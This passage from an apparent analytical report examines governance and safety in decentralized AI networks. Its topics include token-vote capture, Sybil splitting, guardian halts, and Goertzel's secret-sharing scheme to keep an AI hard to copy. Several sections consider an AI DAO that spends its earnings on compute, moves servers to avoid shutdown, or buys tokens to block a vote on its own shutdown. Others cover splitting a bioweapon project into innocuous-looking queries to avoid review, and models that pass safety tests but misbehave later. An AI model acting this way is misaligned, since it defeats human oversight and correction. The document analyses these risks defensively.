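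Requiring 65% of the votes helps a little, because the large holder can no longer pass a proposal with 60%. The holder can still block any proposal, since everyone else together has only 40%. At 10% turnout, a holder with 6.5% of the supply could pass proposals too. In general, if a proposal needs a share m of the votes and turnout is t, holders of a share m × t of all tokens can pass it.

SingularityNET's turnout seems to have been higher than 10%. In 2021, holders approved the Foundation's plan to expand to the Cardano blockchain and issue new tokens. AMBCrypto's *SingularityNET initiates Phase 2 of migration to Cardano* reports that more than 90% voted in favor and counts them as 187,794,269 "members", which must mean tokens. The total vote was therefore at most about 209 million tokens, or 21% of the original supply. The founders and the Foundation had received 260 million tokens at launch,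 more than the total vote. It is unclear how many they still held or whether they voted.

Fetch.ai requires a minimum turnout of 40%. Only holders who had staked their FET, meaning locked it up as a deposit, could vote on the merger, according to FXStreet (2024). Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024) records a turnout of 43.79% on the proposal to bring in AGIX, with 99.55% in favor. Because of the minimum, a holder of 6% could not have won alone. But the minimum also meant that anyone with about 21 million FET, the margin by which turnout passed 40%, could have defeated the merger by not voting. The 1.1 million FET cast against it did not change the result.

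People have already used such weaknesses to take money. In July 2024, a large holder known as Humpy and an allied group, the GoldenBoys, had enough votes in the lending service Compound to assign $24 million of its tokens to a product they controlled (CoinDesk, 2024). They dropped the plan within days, after negotiations.

An attacker can use borrowed money to win a vote. Shreves, in *Governance Exploits in Disguise*, describes how someone borrowed over $1 billion in April 2022, used it to win a vote at the Beanstalk project, and drained about $182 million. After repaying the loans, the attacker kept roughly $80 million. A network can prevent this by counting only tokens that voters held before the proposal was announced, but that wouldn't stop someone who bought tokens well in advance.

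### Measured concentration

Researchers have found that a few holders dominate many DAOs, although they measure this in different ways.

| Source | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pahari and colleagues | 48 DAOs with large treasuries, September 1, 2025 | Share of eligible tokens registered to vote | Under 50% in 32 of the 36 DAOs that require registration |
| *Fairness in Token Delegation* | Aave, Compound, ENS and Uniswap, published in 2025 | Gini coefficient of token holdings | Above 0.99 in all four |
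| *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* | Uniswap, published in 2026 | Number of addresses able to open a proposal | 52 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and 1 when one holder has everything. It can exaggerate how concentrated power is, because thousands of nearly empty wallets push it toward 1 even if hundreds of large holders share control. The Nakamoto coefficient is more useful for judging the danger of capture, because it is the smallest number of holders who could together reach a majority or some other threshold. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) gives both for Nouns, a DAO with a comparatively low Gini of 0.75, where nine holders have half of the supply.

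Neither coefficient can show who is behind a wallet. An exchange may keep the tokens of thousands of customers in one wallet, and one person may own hundreds of wallets. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) adds that counts based on holdings make power look more widely spread than it is, since many tokens are kept in storage and never used to vote. Separate people can also vote as a bloc. In an example in *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025), large holders with 12.6% of the tokens force a "no".

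*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the concentration to rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons. Many DAOs count tokens only if the holder has registered them, which keeps the organization's own reserves from voting but also excludes ordinary holders who never register. At Compound, holders had registered only 19.2% of the tokens, so anyone with slightly more than 9.6% would have had a majority even if every registered token voted. In 15 of the DAOs, voters also have to lock up their tokens for a time, which favors both people who care about the project's future and people rich enough not to need the money.

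Pahari and colleagues didn't sample SingularityNET, Fetch.ai or Ocean Protocol, and there seem to be no comparable measurements for their tokens, AGIX, FET and OCEAN. Evidence from other DAOs makes capture a reasonable worry for these tokens but doesn't show how many holders it would take.

### Turning one voter into a hundred

Square-root voting, also called quadratic voting, is meant to reduce the influence of large token holders. Someone with 1 token gets 1 vote, and someone with 100 tokens gets 10. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) proves that the method reduces the largest holders' share of the vote, increases the smallest holders' share, and improves the Gini and Nakamoto coefficients.

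The proof doesn't help if one person can pose as several voters, which is called a Sybil attack. A holder with 100 tokens in one wallet gets 10 votes, but splitting them among 100 wallets gives 1 vote per wallet, or 100 in all. Splitting a holding evenly among k wallets multiplies its votes by √k, and the holder pays only network fees. Someone who divides 1 million tokens evenly among 10,000 wallets raises their votes from 1,000 to 100,000. A thousand honest people with 100 tokens each would have 10,000 votes between them.

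Under one token, one vote, splitting tokens among wallets gains a voter nothing, because 100 tokens give 100 votes however many wallets hold them. A network that can't identify its voters therefore has to choose between giving power to the rich and giving it to people willing to cheat, and these groups may overlap. CoinDesk could not tell whether the GoldenBoys were a group directed by Humpy or Humpy acting alone.

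### Reputation, identity checks and constitutions

Reputation weighting would let voters earn influence through good work instead of buying it. SingularityNET's Ambassador Program, a volunteer group, already bases membership and decisions on the tasks people have completed, so no one could quickly take it over with borrowed money. But the program has no power over the Foundation, and a system with real power would attract more serious cheating, such as accounts that praise one another. Reputation also favors established members, who may be the people the network most needs to overrule. And members who earn their reputation by translating or programming may know nothing about whether a new AI is dangerous.

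Identity checks are the most direct defense against Sybil attacks. If each person can register only once, splitting tokens among 100 wallets is useless. SingularityNET checked identities for its token sale in 2017, so it could presumably do the same for voters. But whoever runs the checks could exclude opponents, and voters in repressive countries may not want their names on a list. Checks also don't stop a rich holder from paying 100 real people for their votes.

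Constitutional limits would stop an ordinary majority from making some decisions, such as taking members' tokens or abolishing safety tests. If a 75% vote can change the constitution, a large holder could still take control, but would need more tokens. At 10% turnout, the holder would need 7.5% of the supply instead of just over 5%. Making the constitution impossible to change would prevent this, but would also make it impossible to correct its mistakes.

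A smart contract can enforce a limit on spending, but it can't judge whether a service breaks a rule against dangerous AI, so someone has to interpret the rule. In SingularityNET's blueprint, the council suggests an independent body that could enforce ethical standards and a court where people could challenge decisions anonymously. These institutions would probably do more for safety than a new voting formula. They would also give a small group of people a lot of power, so the network would need a way to remove them.

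### Who could stop a dangerous service

Suppose Tomas replaces his translation model with one that helps people break into hospital computers. Several groups could act against the new model, but most could only cut off its customers or its money.

| Layer | Who could act | What they could stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Tomas, his hosting company, or a court with power over them | The model on that server | Copies elsewhere |
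| Marketplace website | SingularityNET | New customers finding the service there | Calls from buyers who have its address |
| Token | The issuer, if it can freeze tokens or get people to accept a new contract | Payments in that token | The model, and payments in other currencies |
| Blockchain | A large enough group of its operators | New payments and changes to records | The model |

Today the server is the most useful place to intervene, because a court order to a hosting company can stop the model within hours, with or without a blockchain. But Goertzel wants Hyperon to run on many machines without a central owner. If an AI ran on 1,000 machines in 40 countries and could keep running on any 100 of them, stopping it would require shutting down at least 901.

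Resistance to interference is one of the main attractions of blockchains. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) lists several advantages, including that no central authority can block or reverse a transaction and that the network survives even if many of its computers go offline. These properties would help keep a dissident's translation service running, but they would do the same for an AI that was attacking hospitals.

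However, people can still exert some control over a blockchain. After the theft from The DAO in 2016, most of Ethereum's operators adopted a software change that took back the stolen ether. A minority refused, and their version of the ledger still runs as Ethereum Classic. *In Code We Trust* (Gazi, 2025) argues that the governance of major blockchains is significantly centralized. This centralization weakens the claim that no one controls them, but it also makes an emergency response more feasible.

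The network could let a group of guardians halt a service. Suppose there are nine guardians, and any three can order a halt. A government that wanted to silence a harmless service would have to corrupt or threaten three of them. A criminal who wanted to keep a dangerous one running would have to win over seven, leaving too few to order a halt. If a halt required seven guardians, the government would need seven and the criminal three. With n guardians and k needed for a halt, it takes k to abuse the power and n − k + 1 to block it. For a fixed n, raising k makes abuse harder but blocking easier.

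For a system that might kill people, it seems better to make halting easy and keep each halt short. For example, three guardians could stop a service for two days, and a larger group would have to agree to any extension. A wrongful halt would then cost Tomas two days' income, which is far less serious than the deaths that a failure to halt could cause. The guardians would still need some way to enforce the halt on the machines.

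### The KuCoin theft

In September 2020, thieves stole about $150 million in tokens from the cryptocurrency exchange KuCoin, including Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET tokens. The two projects responded differently.

Ocean's team replaced its token contract about two days after the theft began. According to CoinDesk (2020), the thief was trying to sell 21 million OCEAN, worth about $8.6 million, and had already sold roughly 330,000. The new contract kept the balances from the old one but cut off the thief. Crowdfund Insider's *Ocean Protocol Devs Perform Hard Fork Following KuCoin Hack* (2020) notes that Etherscan, a widely used website for looking up Ethereum records, recognized the new contract. The old entries on the ledger were unchanged, but the team had persuaded people to count the entries in the new contract instead.

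SingularityNET didn't replace its contract in response to the theft. In an essay the following month, Goertzel explained that the thieves had taken 43 million AGI tokens, worth around $2 million. The Foundation considered a replacement but thought that imposing one would go against the project's decentralized principles. It began preparing a vote. Meanwhile, KuCoin promised that insurance would cover the losses, and the thief sold a large part of the tokens, so there was less to gain. The Foundation dropped the idea. (It did replace the AGI token with AGIX the next year, as part of the expansion to Cardano.)

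Ocean's response was better for the victims of this theft, but SingularityNET's was more faithful to the idea that no central authority should control people's tokens. Ocean's team could have used the same power against an innocent holder if enough exchanges and users had cooperated. Tether, which issues a token meant to stay worth one dollar, could freeze tokens without replacing a contract. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that Tether's technology chief announced freezes totaling $33 million.

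Goertzel acknowledged that voting had been too slow for an emergency. He proposed letting each member name a few "emergency delegates" in advance, any of whom could cast that member's vote at short notice. This would be faster than Fetch.ai's merger votes, which stayed open for five days each. But delegation can concentrate power. *Fairness in Token Delegation* reports that the Gini coefficient of voting power was above 0.94 in every DAO it examined, even after holders had delegated their votes. If thousands of SingularityNET's members named the same three people, those three would have the central off switch that Goertzel wanted to avoid.

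### What voters know

Even a fair and fast vote can leak sensitive information, a risk that Clifton and colleagues raise. The risk grows quickly with the number of voters. Suppose a DAO discovers a technique that could lead to AGI, and each voter independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it. With ten voters, the chance of a leak is about 1%. With 1,000, it is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). The DAO could let a small committee decide instead, but then the other members would have to trust the committee without seeing the evidence.

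Misinformation is a related danger, because a large electorate gives campaigners more people to mislead. Suppose 101 people vote on whether an AI is safe, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a campaign reduces each voter's chance to 40%, that figure falls to about 2%, and adding more voters lowers it further.

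Token holders have a further reason to misjudge the danger, because a successful launch could raise the price of their tokens. The Supervisory Council doubted that SingularityNET left enough room for dissent about AGI, given such large financial incentives to push ahead.

### AI programs with their own money

In his 2016 essay *AI DAOs, and Three Paths to Get There*, Trent McConaghy, who later co-founded Ocean Protocol, described organizations that an AI might run. One of his examples was a program that makes digital art, sells it, and uses the proceeds to make more. A smart contract would hold the money, so the program could keep trading without a human owner.

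The AI DAO that Clifton and colleagues fear would spend its earnings on data and computing power instead. If it started with $1,000 and reinvested a 20% profit every month, it would have about $80,000 after two years. It could rent servers from several companies and move when one of them closed its account. It could cause trouble without being superintelligent, and the usual remedy of asking a bank to freeze its money wouldn't work because the money would be held on a blockchain.

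Clifton and colleagues add that this may not matter, since people might be unable to shut down an AGI even on a company's own servers. That could be true of a superintelligence, but a weaker AI would still depend on people for electricity, computers and money. Being able to cut these off would matter most while the AI was weak, so blockchains could make AI less safe when people still had a good chance of stopping it.

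Researchers now treat AI agents that hold cryptocurrency as a practical concern. Xia and colleagues cite an estimate that the market value of blockchain-based AI agents was $8.6 billion in December 2024, though this reflects investors' hopes more than the agents' abilities. They distinguish agents that assist a person from those that act partly or wholly by themselves. An owner can restrict any of these agents with an expiring key or a spending limit. If Maria lets an agent spend 10 tokens a day with a key that lasts a week, it can lose at most 70 tokens.

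These limits work only if somebody sets them, and an AI DAO might have no owner to do so. The technical standards are also immature. Of 13 proposed Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI agents, only two were final when Xia and colleagues surveyed them, and projects were making up their own security assumptions. According to Balietti and colleagues, it may also be legally impossible to hold any person or organization accountable for an AI's decision.

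AI programs can also take part in governance. On a test network for the Polkadot blockchain, three AI models reviewed a proposal about its treasury and all abstained, according to Subsquare's *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot’s Treasury*. One wrote that the proposal lacked detail. The experiment was harmless, but an AI with its own money could buy tokens and vote on its own shutdown. If 10% of all tokens were used to vote and a shutdown needed a 65% majority, the AI could block it with just over 3.5% of the supply.

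## The 2026 proposal to make a decentralized AI hard to copy

Votes, audits and guardians restrain an AI only on the network that has adopted them, so someone who copies the software can run it elsewhere without them. Nearly all of Goertzel's AI work is open source, and anyone could download Hyperon and replace its beneficial goals with their own. This risk is why Goertzel calls forkability the crux of his safety case.

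Goertzel first argued that a copy of a decentralized AI would lack the live network's shared knowledge and participants, though he admitted that a determined state could rebuild enough of these. *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes a stronger barrier, which he calls "cryptographic laterality". Many machines would each hold a fragment of the AI's most valuable part. They could use that part together, but no machine would ever hold all of it. The essay dates from June 2026 at the earliest, because he wrote it about a week after finishing Part 1, which answers a proposal Anthropic made that month. By then he also had a draft paper with more of the mathematics, which he calls "a first stab".

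### Five shares of the number 7

The scheme starts from secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose Maria wants to hide the number 7 so that any three of her five friends can recover it, but no two can. She works modulo 11, which means that she divides every result by 11 and keeps only the remainder, so 12 becomes 1 and 21 becomes 10. She picks two random numbers, 3 and 2, and writes

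f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² (mod 11)

The first friend gets f(1), the second gets f(2), and so on. The five shares are (1, 1), (2, 10), (3, 1), (4, 7) and (5, 6). Maria then destroys the formula.

Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, and the secret is its value at zero. The first three friends can calculate it as

3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 3 − 30 + 1 = −26

Adding 33, a multiple of 11, gives 7. Any other three friends can do the same with different multipliers.

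If only the first two friends meet, they don't know f(3), which could be any number from 0 to 10. Each possibility gives a different secret, and all eleven are equally likely. The two friends therefore learn nothing about the secret from their shares, and a faster computer wouldn't help.

A file of any size is a long list of numbers, so Maria could share out part of an AI in the same way.

### Computing without opening the secret

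In multiparty computation, the friends calculate with their shares of a secret and reveal only the result. If they instead had to reassemble the secret every time they used it, whoever did so could keep a copy.

Suppose Tomas also has a secret, the number 2, and hides it with 2 + 4x + x². The friends get 7, 3, 1, 1 and 3 from him. Each friend adds Tomas's share to Maria's, which gives 8, 2, 2, 8 and 9 modulo 11. The first three friends combine their totals as before and get 3 × 8 − 3 × 2 + 2 = 20, which is 9 modulo 11. They now know that the two secrets add up to 9, but not what either one is.

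Multiplication is harder because multiplying Maria's formula by Tomas's produces a term in x⁴, and it takes five points to determine such a curve. The friends have to exchange messages after each multiplication to get back to shares that any three of them can use. If each exchange takes a tenth of a second, a chain of 1,000 multiplications takes at least 100 seconds. One ordinary chip could do the same calculation in far less than a thousandth of a second. Running a whole AI this way would be far too slow, so Goertzel wants to protect only a small part of it.

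### The part worth protecting

He chose inference control, which is part of Hyperon's logic engine, Probabilistic Logic Networks. At any point in an argument, the engine could take many steps, and inference control picks one.

Suppose Hyperon is trying to explain why some flies live longer than others. At each point it can choose from 10 steps, such as comparing two genes or looking up a study. If the explanation takes 8 steps, there are 10⁸, or 100 million, paths to search. A controller that reliably narrows each choice to 2 good candidates reduces this to 2⁸, or 256.

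According to Goertzel, computers already carry out logical steps well, and the hard part of making logic work at the scale of AGI is choosing which steps to take. He doesn't think anyone can write down a rule for this choice. Instead, the system would reason slowly and badly at first, record what worked, extract patterns, and use them to guide its next attempts. It would then merge what it had learned in biology, finance and other fields into general habits of reasoning, which Goertzel expects to be more powerful than anything it could learn from one field. He calls this property "super-additivity", meaning that the whole system can do things that are beyond any part someone could practically steal.

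Under the plan, both the controller and the sensitive records it learned from would exist only as shares on many machines. For each protected decision, the machines would jointly compute the next step and reveal only that step. It might be to send a question to a particular node, give one conclusion more weight than another, or refuse the task. The rest of the system would run at normal speed.

| Layer | What it contains | Who can read it |
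|---|---|---|
| Public | Parts of the Atomspace, logic rules, ordinary reasoning | Anyone |
| Local and private | A node's own data, records, and judgments of other nodes | The node's owner |
| Threshold control | Rules for directing questions, merging conclusions and refusing tasks | Nobody, because it exists only as shares |
| Governance and audit | Commitments, proofs, records of approvals, human review | Depends on what the network discloses |

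Only the threshold-control layer needs heavy cryptography. A node would answer an easy, harmless question by itself, and a small committee would review a moderately risky one that involved several nodes. For tasks that could lead to a catastrophe, Goertzel wants approval from a large group for each use of the controller and a review by the network's governing body.

### Who has to take part

Spreading the work over many machines doesn't by itself prevent copying. A log might list 40 nodes as taking part in a chain of reasoning when 39 of them only passed messages to the one that had the answer, and a thief would need to copy only that one. Goertzel therefore asks for "essential laterality", measured by a number k. A conclusion has essential laterality of at least k if hiding any set of fewer than k of its essential nodes makes the network unlikely to reach it again.

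Taken literally, this definition doesn't work well. If hiding any single node ruins the reasoning, hiding nine will presumably ruin it too, so k = 2 and k = 10 are equivalent. A single node going offline could also stop the whole network's reasoning. Goertzel probably means that no group of fewer than k nodes can reach the conclusion alone. Maria's scheme has this property with k = 3, and it still works when two friends are away.

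He also wants the group that approves a task to have the knowledge the task requires, so that "the coalition you need to think the thought" is also the one that unlocks the controller. A question that draws on biology, chemistry, security and ethics might need a minimum number of reputable nodes from each field, plus independent validators.

Having specialist nodes approve dangerous requests is sensible, since chemists are more likely than a random committee to notice a question about nerve gas. But if only seven trusted nodes specialize in toxicology and any four of them can approve a question in that field, an attacker knows which owners to bribe. Someone also has to decide how dangerous each task is before the right group can review it. A careful attacker could split a bioweapon project into 200 questions that each look harmless, and the network might answer all of them without asking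 any group for approval.

### Keeping every copy below the danger line

Goertzel's requirement covers everything an attacker might run, including public code, stolen data, captured nodes and imitations. Take the most capable system that someone with budget B could put together from these in time T, and call its capability at dangerous tasks Fork(B, T). In simplified form, he requires

Fork(B, T) < θ

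where θ is the capability at which a separate system could help cause a catastrophe.

Suppose the whole network scores 100 on some scale and θ is 60. The network is safe from an attacker who can reach 40 with $10 million, but not from a government that can reach 70 with $1 billion. The requirement gets much stricter if θ is low. In Part 1, Goertzel worried that an AGI one-tenth as intelligent as the network might be enough to design a bioweapon. In that case θ would be about 10, and the scheme would have to keep every thief below a tenth of the network's ability. He gives no value for θ, and nobody knows what it is.

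A thief may not need the general controller. Its special value comes from combining many fields, while a terrorist group might care only about biology. The group could take the public code and logic rules, add any language model it can download, and train a new controller on biology alone. Goertzel expects a copy trained on a single field to be less clever than the network. He is probably right, but the copy could still be clever enough to be dangerous.

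Goertzel argues that the protection needn't make the AI much less capable, because there are many ways to be smart. Suppose the best possible method of inference control scores 100, and any score above 95 is acceptable. If a method that scores 96 is also hard to steal, using it loses only 4 points. But if the best hard-to-steal method scores 60, developers have to choose between safety and ability, and a developer in a race would be tempted to choose ability. Goertzel has not shown that any hard-to-steal method comes close enough to the best to avoid this choice.

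Researchers could test this by giving a team of attackers the public code, a few captured nodes and a fixed budget to build a copy, then comparing the copy with the network on 100 difficult but harmless questions. If the network solved 80 and the copy solved 75, protecting the controller would have achieved very little. If the copy solved only 10, Goertzel's idea would look much more promising.

### Ways around the scheme

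Goertzel names most of the weaknesses himself. He calls imitation "the real remaining attack", because multiparty computation doesn't stop someone from watching what the network does and training another AI to imitate it. Developers already use this technique, called distillation, to make small models that behave like large ones.

He would limit how many questions each user can ask, watch for suspicious patterns and plant test tasks. But if each account can ask 1,000 questions a day, someone with 1,000 accounts can collect a million answers in a day, so the limits depend on preventing Sybil attacks. He also wants the controller to keep changing in response to recent contradictions, current reputations and which nodes are online, so that an imitation soon goes out of date. But the contents most worth protecting are supposed to be general habits of reasoning that hold up across many fields.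 Those don't go out of date quickly, so a year-old imitation could still be useful to a bioweapon designer.

An attacker could also corrupt enough of the nodes that hold shares. In Maria's scheme, that means three friends, and the attacker could buy one share in January, another in March and the last in June. Goertzel's design includes resharing, which helps against slow theft like this. The friends jointly add a new random formula whose value at zero is 0, such as 5x + 4x². The first three shares change from 1, 10 and 1 to 10, 3 and 8, which still give 7. If the attacker combines the first friend's old share with the other two friends' new ones, the result is 2 instead of 7. But resharing doesn't help if three friends meet in private and pool their current shares. They would leave no trace on any ledger, so a smart contract couldn't take their deposits.

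Programming errors may be a bigger danger than bribery. Goertzel warns that one debugging log containing the controller in readable form could "quietly destroy the entire story". The learning process is a likely place for such a leak. He wants to keep the sensitive reasoning records as shares but do most of the statistical mining off-chain with ordinary computation. A machine that mined the protected records this way would hold both the records and the patterns it found in readable form. To avoid this, the network would have to mine those records through multiparty computation too, which could be very slow.

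Goertzel also concedes that the network would have little protection when it was new, because it would not yet have accumulated much experience that a thief couldn't reproduce. It might therefore be least protected during the period that worries him most, between the first AGI and superintelligence.

Finally, an authorized group can still use the controller to do harm. If enough approved nodes agree to design a weapon, the cryptography will let them. Goertzel acknowledges that the network would still need working human governance and a way to screen tasks and refuse some of them. The scheme also doesn't change the AGI's own goals, so it offers little protection against loss of control.

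### A secret inside an open AI

In Part 2, Goertzel proposes hiding the component that decides what the AI thinks about next, even though in Part 1 he compared a corporate lab to "a fortress with the lights off" and promised cognition that was public and inspectable.

Much of Hyperon would stay readable, so inspectors could still follow a chain of inferences and check that each step was valid. But they couldn't find out why the controller chose that chain over thousands of others. Suppose someone asks whether a chemical plant is safe, and the controller has learned to avoid reasoning that would lead to closing a plant. Every step in the answer might be correct even though the system never considered evidence of a leak.

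Under Goertzel's scheme, nobody could examine the controller, including the people who built it. A company's engineers can at least examine their model's weights, though they struggle to understand them. The network could let a few trusted auditors reassemble the controller, but then any of them could steal it. It could instead run tests through multiparty computation and publish only the scores, much as an outsider can test a company's model without seeing the weights. That would be useful, but it would give up Hyperon's claimed advantage for the controller, the part that matters most.

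Openness also makes imitation easier. A readable chain of inferences lists each situation the engine was in and the step it took next, which is the data an imitator needs to train a replacement controller. The network could make copying harder by withholding its reasoning on dangerous subjects, but then outsiders couldn't check that reasoning.

Goertzel can fairly reply that this secrecy differs from a company's because no single owner could use what the network hides. That helps against a corrupt executive, but it doesn't help users judge whether the controller is any good.

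### Whether the scheme needs a blockchain

Multiparty computation doesn't require a blockchain or a token. Its founding papers, which *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) cites, appeared between 1982 and 1988, two decades before Bitcoin. *CryptDough* (2026) presents a modern system for analyzing data this way, within one company or across several. Within a company, it can use methods that assume everyone follows the procedure, because legal agreements discourage employees from cheating. Separate organizations may need methods that still work when some participants cheat, and a network of anonymous strangers would certainly need them.

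An ordinary blockchain is also a poor place for secrets. Its nodes all work from the same inputs, but multiparty computation requires each participant to have an input the others can't see. If Maria put three of her shares on a public ledger, anyone could calculate that her secret was 7. ASI Alliance's *ASI:Chain* describes a network that instead executes each smart contract once and then validates the result through a proof. That saves effort, but if a single machine executed the contract, that machine would have access to all the data the contract used. The controller would therefore need separate machinery, whichever chain the network used.

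A ledger could still help with administration by recording which nodes hold shares of the secret, what deposits they have made, and which of them approved a task. Goertzel also sees an advantage in MeTTa, the language that Hyperon and ASI:Chain are to share. He told DL News that a MeTTa contract could explore several alternatives in a knowledge graph before committing to one. Programmers could then write a rule about who must approve a step of reasoning in the same language as the reasoning. This is convenient but not necessary, because programmers can connect two languages and the protection comes from splitting the secret.

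Five universities in different countries could run the same scheme under a contract, and any three of them together could use the controller. They would know one another's identities, could sue a member that cheated, and wouldn't need a coin. But they would also be a small group with a lot of power, which SingularityNET wants to avoid. A blockchain is most useful here if the network is open to strangers, who are also the hardest people to trust with a share.

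### What exists so far

Cryptographic laterality is only a design so far. Goertzel reports no prototype, timings or simulated attacks, and says he is "just getting started" on the mathematics. The closest existing work is software that spreads the Atomspace, which holds Hyperon's knowledge, over many machines. His team was still debugging that software and scaling it up. The new part of the proposal is secret sharing for the controller.

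ASI:Chain isn't ready for it either. SingularityNET and the alliance unveiled the development network with Hyperon Alpha 1 in Lisbon on November 13, 2025, according to the alliance forum page *What exactly did SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance announce at Web Summit*. BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (April 2026) listed a test network as the next stage, due in 2026, and the main network as due in late 2026 or early 2027. The official roadmap from that month also shows that work remained.

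| Part of ASI:Chain | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early versions of the node, wallet and MeTTa compiler | Completed |
| Faster node software and the full procedure for agreeing on blocks | In progress |
| White paper | In progress |
| Staking interface | Not started |
| First section of the chain for running Hyperon | Not started |
| Audits by outsiders | Not started |
| Tuning of the reputation system | Not started |
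| Democratic governance | Not started |

The only roadmap item on multiparty computation is support for wallets that use it, and the alliance had not started that work. By early December 2026 there was still no sign that the main network had opened or that Hyperon was running on it. The alliance plans to add Hyperon in the first version of the main network and democratic governance in the second. Hyperon could therefore start running before members have a formal way to decide who may use its most dangerous abilities.

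## Token incentives, speculation and their critics

Goertzel's plan needs thousands of strangers to run machines, hold shares of a secret, vote and look for flaws, and the network would pay them in tokens. SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol also gave their tokens other uses. Customers spend them on AI services or data, and the issuing organization sells some to pay its researchers. Token holders gain when the price rises, which should give users a reason to help the project succeed.

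These jobs can conflict. Tomas charges 0.02 tokens to translate a headline, so if the token doubles in price, his translations cost twice as many dollars until he changes his listing. If Maria expects the token to double, she would rather keep her 10 tokens than spend them on translations. A rising price helps the issuer pay researchers, but it can discourage people from using the services.

### Whether tokens reward safety

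Suppose a customer pays Tomas 5 cents' worth of tokens for a persuasive letter and uses it to cheat a pensioner out of $500. Running the model costs Tomas 2 cents, so he makes 3 cents. The smart contract has worked as designed, but the price of the letter didn't reflect the pensioner's loss. Companies that sell AI are also tempted to profit from such sales, but the pensioner's lawyer can at least locate a company.

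Safety measures can also put an honest provider at a disadvantage. If a filter against fraud raises Tomas's costs from 2 cents to 3, customers who can't see the filter will tend to choose a cheaper competitor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and other computer scientists (2026), describes a similar problem with datasets. Buyers can't judge the data before they pay, so bad datasets can sell alongside good ones, like "lemons" on a used-car lot. A sealed chip could check that a dataset improves a model without showing anyone the data. Tomas could likewise prove that his filter passed a test, but the network would have to require the test of every provider, because a swindler would otherwise go to one without a filter.

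Oraichain, another AI token project, already makes some payments depend on tests. As Allen and colleagues describe it, each request comes with test cases, and providers must pass enough of them to get paid. The people who supply the test cases receive part of the fee, so if some cases tested for dangerous behavior, people could earn money by testing for safety. The idea is promising, but a model could still pass the tests and misbehave later.

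A smart contract can take a deposit only for a breach it can detect. Allen and colleagues suggest penalizing developers who can't prove that they trained a model as the members had decided. Such proofs aren't yet practical for the most advanced models, and a developer who followed bad instructions would still keep the deposit. Harm also tends to show up late. If Tomas withdraws his deposit after 30 days and the pensioner discovers the fraud in the third month, the contract no longer holds a deposit to take.

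Regulators could make providers pay for harm in other ways, but only if they can find the providers. In the United States, financial regulation of cryptocurrency applies mainly where people exchange it for ordinary money. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that fights money laundering, decided in 2013 that exchanges and issuers count as money transmitters but ordinary users do not. An AI program that earned tokens and spent them on computing might never deal with a regulated business.

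A network could also pay people to attack its models and report what they find, which is called red teaming. Allen and colleagues list how a marketplace can reward this work as an unsolved question. One difficulty is that testers may own the token. Suppose a tester holds $100,000 worth and discovers a flaw that would cut the price by 10% if it became public. Reporting it would cost the tester $10,000, so a $5,000 bounty wouldn't cover the loss. The tester could sell first and report afterwards, which would pass the loss to whoever bought the tokens.

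Insiders may already trade this way. Xia and colleagues cite research by Cong and colleagues finding that people who managed DAO proposals earned 9.5% more than the market around the time they created the proposals. Paying testers in dollars and forbidding them to own the token would reduce the conflict, but it would also mean that the token was a poor way to pay for safety work.

### Bittensor's rewards

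Bittensor, a network with its own token, TAO, tries to pay for useful work by giving newly created tokens to people whose AI models perform well. The network consists of separate markets called subnets, each for one kind of task, such as translation. Before the rules changed in February 2025, 41% of a subnet's new tokens went to "miners", who run the models, and 41% to "validators", who grade the miners' work. The subnet's creator got the remaining 18%.

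A validator's grades count in proportion to its stake, the TAO that it and its supporters have locked up. To limit inflated grades, the network finds the highest grade that validators with at least half the stake support, and lowers any grade above it to that level. One validator with most of the stake can therefore greatly raise or lower a miner's total. Suppose three validators have 60%, 25% and 15% of the stake and give a miner 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. Only 40% of the stake supports a grade above 0.2, so all three grades become 0.2. If the largest validator gives 0.9 instead and the others give 0.1, the 0.9 stands, and the miner's total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

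In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) checked whether the rewards followed performance. They calculated correlations using about 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Role | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
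|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | About 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

The highest correlation for miners, 0.3, accounts for only 9% of the variation in rewards. Lui and Sun conclude that stake largely determines what people earn.

That is less clear for miners than for validators. Validators earn more with a larger stake by design, but the formula that Lui and Sun give for a miner's reward doesn't include the miner's own stake. Successful miners may leave their earnings locked up, in which case high rewards would produce large stakes. The measure of performance is also weak, because it is the network's own "trust" score, which reflects agreement among validators. A miner could give excellent answers that the validators failed to recognize.

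There is stronger evidence that stake is concentrated. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority. Under the grading rule, a few large holders could decide whose AI got paid.

Lui and Sun tested several remedies by recalculating past rewards. Giving trusted miners a bonus of up to 20% raised the correlation between performance and reward by only 0.009. Basing miners' rewards mostly on trust raised it by as much as 0.36, but nearly eliminated the link between stake and reward. Capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%, though a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting tokens among many wallets.

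Both researchers work at FLock.io, another blockchain AI company. Their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the figures may not describe the network today. They do show that paying for AI work with a token doesn't guarantee that the best work earns the most.

Bittensor's structure could still be useful for safety research. Allen and colleagues point out that because each subnet sets its own rewards, researchers could run controlled experiments on how rewards affect model quality. For example, two subnets could pay for the same translations, but only one would deduct points when a model helps with fraud.

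### How much use a price implies

A simple formula connects the value of a payment token with the sales it pays for:

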